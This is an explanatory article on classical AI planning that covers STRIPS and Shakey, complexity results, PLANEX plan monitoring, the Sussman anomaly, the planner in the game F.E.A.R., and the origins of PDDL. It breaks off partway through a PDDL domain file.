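# STRIPS, PDDL and classical planning: general-purpose planners and the models they need

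## What a planning problem is and why solving one is hard

Classical planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, receives a formal description of a world, the actions possible in it and a goal, and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The description of the world's objects and actions is called a planning model. Histories of the field usually start in 1971 with STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote for a robot called Shakey. Since 1998, most researchers have written their descriptions in a shared language, PDDL. Throughout the field's history, researchers have found it difficult to get a single planner to behave sensibly in any domain that somebody describes to it. People have also found the descriptions hard to write and check.

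### States, actions and a small delivery

The smallest piece of a model is the atom, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the van is at A". A state is the set of atoms that are true at one moment; all other atoms are false. An action is a step the agent can take. Three sets of atoms define it: preconditions, which must be true beforehand; add effects, which the action makes true; and delete effects, which it makes false.

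The notation has settled into the form that Nguyen uses in *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026). A planning task is a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩, where F is the set of all atoms, I the initial state, A the set of actions and G the set of atoms that the goal requires. An action a applies in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

s[a] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

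Applying an action removes its delete effects from the current state, then adds its add effects, and leaves everything else unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that leads from I to a state containing every atom of G. Older papers differ in small ways. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, also lets a precondition require that an atom be false, and lets the agent attempt any action at any time, with no effect if the preconditions fail.

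For example, a van at A might have to fetch a parcel from C and bring it back to A. The only roads are A–B and B–C. Seven atoms describe the state: three for the van's position, three for the parcel lying at A, B or C, and one for the parcel being in the van. The roads never change, so they need no atoms and only determine which drives are possible. Three action schemas, which are actions written with variables, describe everything the van can do.

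| Schema | Preconditions | Delete effects | Add effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive from x to y | van at x | van at x | van at y |
| load at x | van at x, parcel at x | parcel at x | parcel in van |
| unload at x | van at x, parcel in van | parcel in van | parcel at x |

Filling in the places gives ten concrete actions: four drives (each road in both directions), three loads and three unloads. The shortest plan uses six actions.

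| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | van at A, parcel at C |
| 1 | drive from A to B | van at B, parcel at C |
| 2 | drive from B to C | van at C, parcel at C |
| 3 | load at C | van at C, parcel in van |
| 4 | drive from C to B | van at B, parcel in van |
| 5 | drive from B to A | van at A, parcel in van |
| 6 | unload at A | van at A, parcel at A |

No shorter plan works, because the van must make two drives out and two back, and the parcel must be loaded and unloaded. The goal includes only the parcel, so the van may end up anywhere.

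Seven atoms allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of true and false, but the actions can reach only 12 of them from the start (three positions of the van times four of the parcel). The other 116 make no sense; some, for example, put the van in two places at once or in none. The notation does not forbid these combinations. The van is never in two places at once only because whoever wrote the drive schema made it delete the old position as well as add the new one.

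The schemas apply to any map and any number of places. PDDL puts them in a domain description, which is separate from the problem instances, and each instance supplies its own objects, initial state and goal (*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, 2026).

The van lives in a tidy world, and the word "classical" is shorthand for the ways in which it is tidy:

- There is one agent, and nothing changes unless it acts.
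- The planner knows the initial state completely.
- The sets of states and actions are finite.
- Each action has exactly one outcome, takes no time, and finishes before the next begins.
- The goal is a condition on the final state.

Real deliveries break most of these assumptions. Roads close, drives take forty minutes, and another courier may pick up the parcel first. But when the assumptions hold, a planner can compute the state after each action in advance, so a list of actions is enough, and the van could carry it out without observing anything along the way. Later versions of PDDL drop some of the assumptions, for example by adding durations.

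### One planner for every domain

A domain-independent planner takes any model in its input language and contains no knowledge specific to vans, parcels or any other domain. The alternative is a program written for one domain, which can be extremely good. The standard example is Blocks World, where blocks stand in stacks on a table and an arm moves one uncovered block at a time. In *Blocks World*, Slaney and Thiébaux list their 1995 report subtitled "Ten Thousand Blocks in Under a Second" and a program that finds shortest plans for up to about 150 blocks. In *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), they offer their special-purpose algorithms as a standard of comparison for general planners.

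General planners are useful mostly because there are many domains and they change. If the road from C to B becomes one-way, the user deletes one drive action from the model and leaves the planner as it was. A delivery program whose author assumed that every outward route also works on the way home would need rewriting, and it would be no use for scheduling a telescope. With a general planner, people describe each domain instead of writing a program for it. Whether this saves work depends on how hard the description is to get right.

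Domain-specific knowledge still helps. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one set of search rules per domain. The rules mark the few decisions where a search may have to backtrack. With them, the procedure solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks, most within a second, and solved more than the general planners LAMA and BFWS. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the rules for each domain had to be learned before the test began.

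### Any plan, or the best one

Satisficing planning means finding any valid plan, while optimal planning means finding one with the lowest cost, which in the simplest case is the number of actions. The difference hardly shows with the single parcel, but it becomes clear when there is a second parcel at B that also has to go to A. A van that fetches the parcels one after the other needs four actions for the near one and six for the far one, ten in all, while a van that picks up both on one round trip needs eight.

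The first strategy needs almost no thought, and it still works with a hundred parcels. Bylander mentions an equally simple method for Blocks World, which is to put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan in Blocks World is NP-hard, which means that every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of blocks in the worst case. The simple method runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of blocks.

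The gap between finding an optimal plan and finding any plan can be as wide in practice even where theory gives no reason for it. Gripper, a competition domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms, is provably easy to solve optimally. Yet *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (2007) reports that two of the best optimal planners of the day solved no more than 8 of its 20 standard tasks, while satisficing planners such as FF solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Plain breadth-first search, which tries all one-action sequences, then all two-action sequences and so on, solved the same 8 quickly.

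### Why a planner can't just try everything

Breadth-first search solves the delivery problem at once because there are only 12 states to search. In Blocks World, the number of states grows quickly as blocks are added. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 ways: six orders for a single stack, six ways to make a pair and leave one block alone, and one way with all three on the table. The count rises to 73 for four blocks, 501 for five and 58,941,091 for ten, matching the entry *Number of "sets of lists"* in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

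A modern computer can still go through 59 million states. Twenty blocks have about 3.3 × 10²⁰ states, and a machine examining a billion states a second would need about ten thousand years to go through them.

The task description, meanwhile, stays short. In Bylander's encoding, b blocks need b² + b atoms and b³ − b² actions, so ten blocks need 110 atoms and 900 actions, and twenty need 420 atoms and 7,600 actions. This mismatch between the short description and the large state graph is the main reason planning is hard. Helmert (2009) explains in the lecture slides *Computational complexity of classical planning* that simple algorithms can plan in time polynomial in the size of the state graph, but not in the size of the task description, which is all the planner receives.

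### Bylander's result

Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a planning task has a plan is, in general, PSPACE-complete. It is therefore almost certain that no algorithm can avoid walking through the graph on every task. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in this class and is as hard as anything in it, so a fast method for planning would yield a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE.

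The first half of the proof shows that a modest amount of memory is enough. With n atoms there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, because cutting out the loop would make it shorter. It therefore has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. That may still be too many to store, so Bylander's procedure never writes out the whole plan. To check whether at most N actions can lead from one state to another, it tries every possible halfway state and checks each half in the same way, with a limit of N/2 actions. At any moment it stores only one halfway state per level of halving, and there are about n levels, so the delivery task needs seven stored states. The procedure is useful for the proof but too slow for actual planning. With 128 candidate states and two halves at each level, it may make up to 2⁵⁶ one-step checks on the delivery task, which has only 12 reachable states.

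The second half shows that planning is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander converts a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, into a planning task. Atoms record the symbol on each square, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. Three actions carry out one step of the machine: the first combines the position, internal state and symbol into a single atom, the second rewrites the symbol, and the third moves the head. The goal is the single atom "accept". A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input, and the number of actions is polynomial if the machine's memory is polynomial.

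None of these actions has more than two preconditions and two effects, the same number as loading the parcel in the delivery example. So even simple actions are enough to make planning hard if they can undo each other's effects.

Finding a plan is easy when actions never undo anything. If preconditions only require atoms to be true and no action deletes an atom, applying one action can never make another inapplicable. A planner can therefore keep applying actions until no new atom appears, then check whether it has reached the goal. With n atoms, it needs at most n actions that add something new. Few real domains meet these conditions, because a van that drives from A to B stops being at A. Even with these restrictions, finding the shortest plan is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions one can check quickly.

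The border between hard and easy planning problems is only partly known. Jonsson and colleagues proved in 2014 that planning stays PSPACE-complete when every action has two preconditions and one effect. The case of one precondition and one effect was still open in February 2026, when Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues tried to settle it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* by studying how long shortest plans can get. The longest shortest plan has 29 actions with five atoms and 39 with six, well short of the 63 that the general bound allows for six atoms. The check for six atoms took about two weeks on one processor core.

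All of this rests on the unproven assumption that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, which are in turn harder than problems solvable in polynomial time. Bylander makes this customary assumption, but notes that nobody had proved even that some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time. In October 2026, Drexler and colleagues still needed the condition "unless NP = PSPACE".

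### Hard in general, often easy in particular

Bylander called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". Yet Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, describes vast progress between 1998 and 2004 in the size of the tasks that general planners could solve. He credits this mainly to heuristics, which estimate the remaining distance to the goal.

Bylander's theorem covers every task that can be written in the language, including tasks that encode Turing machines. A delivery company has a much narrower set of tasks, which can be easier to solve. Helmert (2006), in *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, analysed the domains of two International Planning Competitions individually. In five of them, including truck deliveries and satellite observations, a planner can find some plan in polynomial time by achieving one part of the goal after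 another, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. In a domain about restoring power to a damaged network, even a shortest plan can be found in polynomial time. In a domain about moving oil products through pipelines, finding any plan at all is NP-hard.

Helmert proved that one realistic domain, Airport, is PSPACE-complete, which puts it at the top of the scale. Airport models aircraft taxiing on the ground, and some of its test tasks use data from Munich Airport. The proof builds airports out of sliding-token puzzles, in which the shortest solution can have exponentially many moves. No one would lay out real taxiways this way, so even this result is weak evidence of how hard it is to plan ordinary traffic at an airport like Munich.

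Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, argue that PSPACE-completeness is a poor measure of how hard planning is in practice. They say a major reason planning is PSPACE-complete is that plans can be exponentially long in the worst case, and many applications never produce such plans. The classification is also very coarse. They prove that a planning language remains PSPACE-complete even if working out the effect of a single action is itself a PSPACE-complete problem. PSPACE-completeness therefore doesn't distinguish such a language from plain STRIPS, and it can't be used to judge whether a practical problem, such as planning a van's deliveries, can be solved.

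Width is a finer measure of difficulty. If a task has width at most k, a shortest plan can be found by a breadth-first search that keeps a new state only if it makes some combination of at most k atoms true for the first time. On the ten-block table, with 110 atoms and k = 2, there are 6,105 such combinations, so the search keeps at most that many of the 59 million states. Nguyen notes that many benchmark domains have small width when the goal is a single atom. With larger goals allowed, Blocks World has unbounded width unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

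However, a planner can't efficiently use width to recognise easy tasks. Nguyen proves that distinguishing a task of width 1 from one whose width grows in proportion to the number of atoms is NP-hard, even when the task's only shortest plan is known. Researchers therefore learn most of what they know about which tasks a planner can solve by running it on test tasks and counting how many it solves within fixed time and memory limits.

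## STRIPS: the planner built for Shakey the robot

Shakey was a motorised cart about the size of a small refrigerator. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, built it and experimented with it between 1966 and 1972. It carried a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers, and got its name because the camera shook when it moved. It had no arm, so it could move objects only by pushing them. It worked in a few rooms containing large painted boxes, and a typical task was to push two boxes together or fetch one from the room next door.

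*Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes the robot's control software in four layers. The lowest turned the wheels and the camera. The next contained ready-made routines, such as going through a doorway. STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, arranged these routines into plans, and a program called PLANEX supervised the robot as it carried them out.

### What an action leaves unchanged

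SRI had a planner before STRIPS. Cordell Green had written a theorem prover called QA3, a program that tries to derive a logical formula from a set of others, and used it to derive plans. Every statement has an extra argument for the situation in which it holds, so "the van is at A" becomes "the van is at A in situation s₀". A general axiom states that if the van is at x in some situation, and a road joins x and y, then the van is at y in the situation that results from driving there. To get a plan, the user asks the prover to show that there is a situation in which the parcel is at A. The proof has to construct this situation as the result of a series of actions, and those actions are the plan.

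After the first drive, the axiom implies that the van is at B, but it doesn't imply that the parcel is still at C. A theorem prover derives only what the axioms imply, so the model needs another axiom stating that driving leaves parcels where they are. It also needs one stating that a parcel in the van stays in the van during a drive, and two more stating that loading and unloading don't move the van. If the model also records the parcel's colour, it needs another three axioms, because driving, loading and unloading all leave the colour unchanged. Finding a workable way to state everything that an action doesn't change is known as the frame problem.

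Once the axioms are written, the prover still has to apply them. To show that the van can load the parcel after two drives, it must prove that the parcel stays in place during the first drive and again during the second, and it must do the same for any other fact that matters later. A typical description of Shakey's rooms had about 160 formulas, and almost all of them stayed true whatever the robot did. In *STRIPS*, Fikes and Nilsson (1971) blame the frame problem for the failure of Green's planner on all but trivial tasks.

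Their answer was to stop deriving the effects of actions by logic. They described each action by a precondition, a delete list and an add list, which work like the delete and add effects in the previous section. Anything on neither list carries over to the next state. This rule, the "STRIPS assumption", replaces all the frame axioms. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that they chose it for practical reasons, because the robot needed a planner and the logical theories that might have solved the problem properly didn't exist yet.

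In 1971, a STRIPS state was a set of formulas in first-order logic, which made it richer than a state in the modern set-based definition. It could contain general rules, such as "an object in one place is not in any other place", as well as plain facts about where the boxes stood. Since most of these formulas never changed, STRIPS stored them once and recorded only how each new state differed from the initial one.

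### From a failed proof to a plan

STRIPS still used a theorem prover, but only to check whether the goal or an action's precondition was true in a single state. To move between states, it used means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had developed for their General Problem Solver. The program looks for a difference between the current state and the goal, then for an action that would reduce it. If the action isn't applicable yet, its precondition becomes a new goal, which the program treats in the same way.

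Somebody has to define what counts as a difference, and Fikes and Nilsson found that the theorem prover could supply the definition. A failed proof leaves some statements unfinished, and an action is relevant if its add list contains something that would let the proof continue.

The main example in the STRIPS paper has a robot at place a and three boxes at b, c and d. The robot can go from one place to another, and it can push a box if it is at the same place as the box. The goal is to have all three boxes together at any one place. To prove the goal by contradiction, the prover assumes that every place is missing at least one box, and checks whether this conflicts with the facts. Box 1 is at b, so the assumption implies that box 2 or box 3 is missing from b. Both are missing, so there is no contradiction, and the same happens at c and d. The proof stops there. It could continue if box 2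 were at b, and pushing is the only action that adds the position of a box.

| Current goal | Result of the proof | What STRIPS does next |
|---|---|---|
| All boxes at one place | Fails; box 2 at b would help | Selects "push box 2 to b" and takes its precondition as a subgoal |
| Robot at the same place as box 2 | Fails; the robot at c would help | Selects "go to c" and takes its precondition as a subgoal |
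| Robot at some starting place | Succeeds, with a as the place | Applies "go from a to c" |
| Robot at the same place as box 2 | Succeeds, with c as the place | Applies "push box 2 from c to b" |
| All boxes at one place | Fails; box 3 at b would help | Repeats the procedure for box 3 |

The complete plan is to go from a to c, push box 2 to b, go from b to d, and push box 3 to b. STRIPS selected the first push before the walk that has to precede it, so it doesn't necessarily find actions in the order the robot performs them. When several actions are relevant, it keeps the alternatives in a search tree and can return to them. Green's planner had solved an easier, two-action version but couldn't solve this one.

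### Three tasks in a corridor

Fikes and Nilsson then tested STRIPS on a model of a corridor with four rooms. The robot started in a room with three boxes and a lightswitch too high to reach from the floor. All three tasks used the same set of actions. In the results below, a node is a state together with the list of goals still to be achieved from it.

| Task | Total time (seconds) | Theorem proving (seconds) | Nodes on the solution path | Nodes in the whole search | Actions in the plan |
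|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the lightswitch | 113.1 | 83.0 | 13 | 21 | 6 |
| Push three boxes together | 66.0 | 49.6 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Go to a place in another room | 123.0 | 104.9 | 11 | 12 | 5 |

STRIPS explored few unnecessary nodes. Even on the lightswitch task, 13 of the 21 nodes in its search tree lay on the path to the solution. It was slow because the proofs took between 73 and 85 per cent of the time. Fikes and Nilsson gave the exact times little weight, since much of the program ran as uncompiled code. Three short tasks in one building are weak evidence that a planner is general, although the same program solved all three without changes.

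The plan for the lightswitch includes two unnecessary actions. The robot goes to box 1, climbs onto it, climbs off again, pushes it to the lightswitch, climbs on a second time and turns on the light. Without the first climb on and off, the plan would need four actions instead of six. The authors attribute this to the search, which tended to follow one line as deep as it would go. To turn on the light, the robot must be on a box and the box must be next to the switch. The order of the actions suggests that STRIPS dealt first with getting onto the box and only then with moving it, which the robot can't do while standing on it. The real Shakey could neither climb boxes nor turn on lights, so it never carried out the plan.

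The published model also names its doors inconsistently. It declares D1 to D4 to be doors, but the doors are DOOR1 to DOOR4 in the formulas that connect the rooms. This did no harm because none of the actions checks whether an object is a door. The actions the group used a year later do check this, so with them the trip to another room would have been impossible.

### Carrying out a plan with a real robot

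A planner for puzzles only has to produce a plan, but Shakey also had to carry it out. Its wheels slipped and its map went out of date, so the state after an action often differed from the one in the plan. Replanning after every step would have solved the problem, but it was too slow because each plan took a minute or two. It was also usually unnecessary, because most of the differences didn't matter. If a box in another room has moved by a metre, for example, the robot can usually carry on. Builders of reactive robots later made the slowness of planning one of their arguments against it.

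Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, therefore worked out for each step what must be true for the rest of the plan to succeed. They called these conditions a kernel. It contains everything that the remaining actions and the goal need, except what those actions will bring about. The kernels for the six-step delivery from the previous section look like this.

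| Step | Action | What it needs, and where that came from | Kernel before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | drive from A to B | van at A (start) | van at A, parcel at C |
| 2 | drive from B to C | van at B (step 1) | van at B, parcel at C |
| 3 | load at C | van at C (step 2), parcel at C (start) | van at C, parcel at C |
| 4 | drive from C to B | van at C (step 2) | van at C, parcel in van |
| 5 | drive from B to A | van at B (step 4) | van at B, parcel in van |
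| 6 | unload at A | van at A (step 5), parcel in van (step 3) | van at A, parcel in van |
| – | (goal) | parcel at A (step 6) | parcel at A |

A second parcel at B that nobody had asked for would appear in none of the kernels, so the monitor would ignore it. The SRI group stored the same information in a triangular grid, the triangle table, with a row and a column for each action. Each column holds the facts its action added, for as long as they stay true, and marks in each row show which facts that row's action needs. Each kernel is a rectangle in the lower left part of the grid.

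After every action, PLANEX compared the kernels with the current state, working backwards from the goal, and continued the plan from the first kernel that was true. If nothing disturbs the delivery, the van performs the six actions in order. If someone has already brought the parcel to B and loads it when the van arrives, the kernel before step 5 is true, so the van skips the trip to C and drives home. If the driver drops the parcel at C, the kernel before step 3 is still true, and the van repeats the loading. If the van reaches B and the parcel is lying on the ground there, no kernel is true, and PLANEX has to call STRIPS for a new plan. A few actions are usually enough to get back to the old plan. Here, loading the parcel at B makes the kernel before step 5 true.

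Checking backwards from the goal could repair a bad plan. In the lightswitch plan, the robot climbs onto the box and off again, which leaves the state unchanged. PLANEX would find that the kernel for pushing the box was already true and would skip both climbs.

The group also used variables to replace the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes in a finished plan. In one run with the real robot, Shakey was on its way through a second room into a third when it found a box blocking the door. PLANEX filled in the variables differently and sent the robot through a fourth room, without making a new plan. When a plan pushed two boxes to different places, the program had to add the condition that the two variables stand for different boxes, because otherwise the plan could put one box in two places at once.

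STRIPS could use these generalised plans as single large actions in later tasks. For a task that started in one room and required pushing three boxes together in the next, this cut the total time from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds. STRIPS could not solve one eleven-action task without stored plans, but solved it in 9 minutes 13 seconds with them. The researchers had arranged the tasks so that later ones could reuse parts of earlier plans, so these are favourable cases. They warned that a system that keeps storing plans must forget some of them or be overwhelmed by them.

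Fikes and Nilsson acknowledged in 1993 that PLANEX's monitoring had limits. It treated every sensor report as correct, and it tended to keep the old plan even when the changed situation allowed a much shorter one.

### Three blocks and two goals

The detour in the lightswitch plan is a mild case of a more general weakness. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in his 1973 doctoral thesis at MIT. It involves only three blocks, with C on top of A, and A and B on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. As usual in Blocks World, the arm can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

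| Approach | Moves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve "A on B" first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| Achieve "B on C" first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Shortest plan | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

Whichever goal the planner achieves first, it has to undo that goal to reach the other. The planner therefore has to interleave its work on the two goals. In the shortest plan, the first move prepares for putting A on B, the second puts B on C, and the third puts A on B.

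STRIPS can't find this plan because it applies a selected action as soon as the action's precondition is true. It moves C to the table only to clear A so that A can go onto B. Once A is clear, it puts A onto B immediately, without first putting B onto C. If it selects "put B onto C" at the start, the precondition is already true, so the arm puts B onto C while C is still on A. Backtracking doesn't help, since the three-move plan is nowhere in the search tree.

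STRIPS chose actions by their add lists alone, which Fikes and Nilsson noted in 1993 is only a rule of thumb. Putting A onto B adds the fact that one half of the goal requires, but it also deletes the fact that B is clear, which the other half depends on. Later planners avoided this problem in various ways, for example by leaving the order of actions open until they had to choose. The STRIPS notation didn't need to change, because the shortest plan is valid in it and the fault is in the search.

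### When a true statement makes the planner wrong

The other well-known flaw is in the notation itself, and Fikes and Nilsson had seen part of it in 1971. Suppose box 1 and box 2 are close together, and the prover has derived "box 1 is next to box 2" from their positions and stored it in the state. When the robot pushes box 1 to the other end of the room, the delete list removes its old position. Unless the derived statement is removed too, it stays in the state even though it is now false. To handle this, STRIPS divided predicates into basic and derived ones. Whoever wrote an action had to list only the basic facts it deletes, and each derived statement was stored with a record of the basic facts it depended on.

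Vladimir Lifschitz found that this wasn't enough. John McCarthy's note *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985) describes the problem as an instability, in which adding a true formula to a state can lead to a contradiction after a later action. In the delivery example, the van starts at A and the parcel at C. The formula "the van is at A or the parcel is in the van" is also true, because its first half is true. It looks redundant, and it contains only basic predicates, so the 1971 bookkeeping doesn't apply to it.

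Now the van drives to B, which deletes "van at A" and adds "van at B". The "or" formula is on neither list, so it stays. If the state also contains the general rule that the van is in only one place, the theorem prover can derive that the van is not at A, and therefore that the parcel is in the van. Given the goal of bringing the parcel to B, STRIPS could now return a two-action plan, driving to B and unloading, even though the parcel is still at C. The state also contains "parcel at C", so adding the rule that a parcel in the van is nowhere else makes the state contradictory, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction.

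In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987), Lifschitz gave a condition under which this can't happen. Actions may change only atoms, and any more complicated formula in a state must be true in every possible state of the world. This allows "The van is in only one place" but not "The van is at A or the parcel is in the van", which becomes false when the van leaves A without the parcel.

*Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a computer-checked proof of the result, covers the simpler case in which states and add lists contain only atoms. It also assumes that the initial description is true and that each action's description matches the real action. This means that whenever the precondition holds, the action is possible, everything on the add list becomes true, anything deleted and not added back becomes false, and all other atoms keep their values. The theorem guarantees that every plan the system accepts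 can be carried out and that the final description is true of the final state.

Modern planners meet the condition on formulas automatically, because their states and lists contain only atoms, as in the definition in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025). This restriction also removed the part of STRIPS that took the most computation, since checking a precondition now means looking up a few atoms instead of searching for a proof. But no theorem can establish that the lists match the real actions. If the drive action's delete list omits the van's old position, the proof no longer applies, and the planner cannot detect the error.

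In 1993, Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and STRIPS itself "extremely limited", both in the planning issues it addressed and in the complexity of the problems it could solve. They suggested that such severe simplifications may have been necessary for any early progress. They thought the representation of actions was arguably their main technical contribution, and later use supports this view. Nilsson observes in the history by Kuipers and colleagues that most modern planners use STRIPS rules or something derived from them, while the STRIPS program itself is no longer used.

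### Soldiers, assassins and rats

In 1971, some researchers asked why a robot should plan sequences of actions that a programmer could easily write by hand. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any stock of hand-written procedures is finite, and that a robot needs a way to combine them for tasks they don't quite cover. Three decades later, the games studio Monolith Productions had too many hand-written procedures, so it built a STRIPS-style planner into *F.E.A.R.*, a shooting game released in 2005.

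Orkin (2006), in *Three States and a Plan*, explains the decision from the developer's side. In Monolith's earlier games, each goal of a computer-controlled character came with a finite state machine, a diagram that specifies what the character does in each situation and when it switches to something else. In one of those games, only the unfit policemen stopped to catch their breath during a chase, but the programmers had to add a branch for this to the diagram that all chasing characters shared. After two years of such additions, the diagrams had become unmanageable. Orkin says planning helped with combining many behaviours, on a project with one programmer for all the characters. He doesn't claim that it made any single behaviour possible for the first time.

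The characters in *F.E.A.R.* still have a state machine, but with only three states, which amount to walking somewhere or playing an animation. A planner chooses the sequence of actions. Each character has prioritised goals, and the planner tries to satisfy the most urgent one. It starts from the goal and looks for actions whose effects would achieve it, then for actions that achieve their preconditions, much as STRIPS did. It uses A* to decide which partial plan to extend. Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had invented this search method for Shakey's route-finding. A* always continues from the option with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated cost remaining.

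*Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (Orkin, 2005) describes a soldier choosing how to kill an enemy. A plain attack needs only a loaded gun. An attack from cover also requires the soldier to be in a covered position, so it takes an extra action to get there. If every action costs 1, the plain attack costs 1 in total and the attack from cover costs 2, so the soldier stands in the open and shoots. The developers wanted soldiers to look intelligent, so they raised the cost of the plain attack to 5. The soldier now runs to cover first if there is any.

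Monolith also simplified the description of states by replacing add and delete lists with a fixed array. The array has one slot for each property, such as whether the weapon is loaded or where the character is. Writing a new value into a slot overwrites the old one, so a forgotten delete effect can't leave a character in two places. A character can therefore consider only one enemy and one weapon at a time, which other parts of the program select beforehand. An early prototype allowed more complicated preconditions, including "or" conditions and conditions involving several characters, but it was too slow. The planner has to finish within a single frame, a small fraction of a second, while the computer is also drawing the scene.

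Some facts don't fit into the array. For example, whether there is a safe escape route takes a long time to compute and rarely matters. Actions can therefore include ordinary program code that checks such a condition when the planner considers them. Other code starts the action and lets it run for as long as it takes, whereas in STRIPS every action was instantaneous. Separate routines gather information that is slow to compute but that characters need all the time, such as which covered positions are nearby, and spread the work over many frames.

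Orkin shows the effect of different action sets by putting three characters in the same warehouse with the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walks around until he sees the player and then shoots. The assassin, whose actions include lunging and hand-to-hand attacks, moves through the building invisibly, clings to a wall, and jumps down when the player comes into view. The rat has no action for killing, so the planner finds no plan for that goal and the rat keeps patrolling. Late in development, the team added flying drones by combining a ghost's actions for moving through the air with a soldier's actions for shooting.

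New plans also let characters deal with obstacles. If the player holds a door shut, a soldier tries to open it and fails. The game records the failure, and the next plan is to kick the door. When that fails too, the soldier dives through a window. Soldiers also surprised the developers by turning their heads to watch a grenade land when they were too far away to be in danger. Nobody had programmed this. The planner treated the grenade as a disturbance to deal with, but the actions for escaping weren't valid at that distance. The next best action was to look at the source. This action was meant for strange noises, and its listed effect was that the disturbance no longer existed. That isn't accurate for a grenade, but the behaviour looked right on the screen, which was all the game needed.

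The evidence for this is a developer's account of a finished product, with no measurements and no comparison with the older method on the same game. The planner also did less than players thought. It controlled only individual characters, while a simpler, purpose-built program gave orders to the squads. Soldiers who seemed to be surrounding the player were often taking the only free route to the next covered position. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, but the game had no way to send any. Players assumed that the next soldiers they met had answered the call.

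## PDDL: a common language for the 1998 planning competition

Until 1998, most planners had their own input language, and their developers tested them on problems they had picked themselves. To compare two planners, researchers had to rewrite the test problems by hand, and small differences in the rewriting could change the results a great deal. The closest thing to a shared collection of problems was the set of examples that came with a widely used planner such as UCPOP, from the University of Washington.

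The organisers of AIPS-98, a planning conference in Pittsburgh in June 1998, wanted planners to compete on problems that the entrants had never seen, which required a common language. A committee chaired by Drew McDermott of Yale University drew up the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the committee's manual, is based on the manual for UCPOP. It also lists five other notations that the committee drew on, most of them the input languages of particular planners. Several committee members had worked on these systems: Daniel Weld on UCPOP, David Wilkins on SIPE and Manuela Veloso on Prodigy.

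The language kept changing while the entrants were trying to support it, and some researchers who wanted to compete couldn't adapt their programs in time. The manual is dated October 1998, four months after the competition.

### What ADL adds to STRIPS

A STRIPS action has a fixed list of preconditions and always makes the same changes. In the late 1980s, Edwin Pednault proposed a richer notation, the Action Description Language (ADL), in which an action's effects can depend on the state. PDDL includes most of ADL, and Bacchus (2000), in *The Role of Logic in Planning*, describes it as a syntactic variant of ADL.

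In Pednault's best-known example, a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside are at home. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck still at home. The solution is to take out the paycheck, put in the dictionary and carry the briefcase to the office. Carrying the briefcase also moves whatever is in it, so its effect is "for every object, when it is in the briefcase, it is now at the new place and no longer at the old one".

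STRIPS has no "when" for conditional effects, so the direct translation needs a separate carrying action for every possible set of contents. With ten objects, that makes 1,024 versions of each trip. Other translations need fewer actions but make the plans longer. ADL's other additions are easier to replace.

| ADL addition | Example | How to write it in STRIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The van may enter a yard if no other van is there | Add an atom "yard free" and have every action keep it up to date |
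| Disjunction | Loading needs a ramp or a forklift | Write one loading action for each |
| Quantifiers | The van may go to the car wash if every parcel is out of it | List all the parcels |
| Conditional effects | Carrying a briefcase moves what is inside | Write one action for each possible set of contents |

The delivery example avoids conditional effects because of how its atoms are chosen. Loading deletes "parcel at C", so a parcel in the van has no location of its own, and driving changes only the van's location. In Pednault's version, the paycheck keeps its own location even while it is in the briefcase, so every trip has to change the location of the briefcase and everything in it.

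PDDL allows much more in preconditions than in effects. A precondition can contain "or", but an effect cannot, because the action could then lead to more than one state.

### The delivery task in PDDL

A PDDL task normally consists of two files. The domain file describes what is true of every delivery:

```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types place van parcel)
  (:predicates
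    (road ?x ?y - place)
    (van-at ?v - van ?x - place)
    (parcel-at ?p - parcel ?x - place)
    (in ?p - parcel ?v - van))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?v - van ?x ?y - place)
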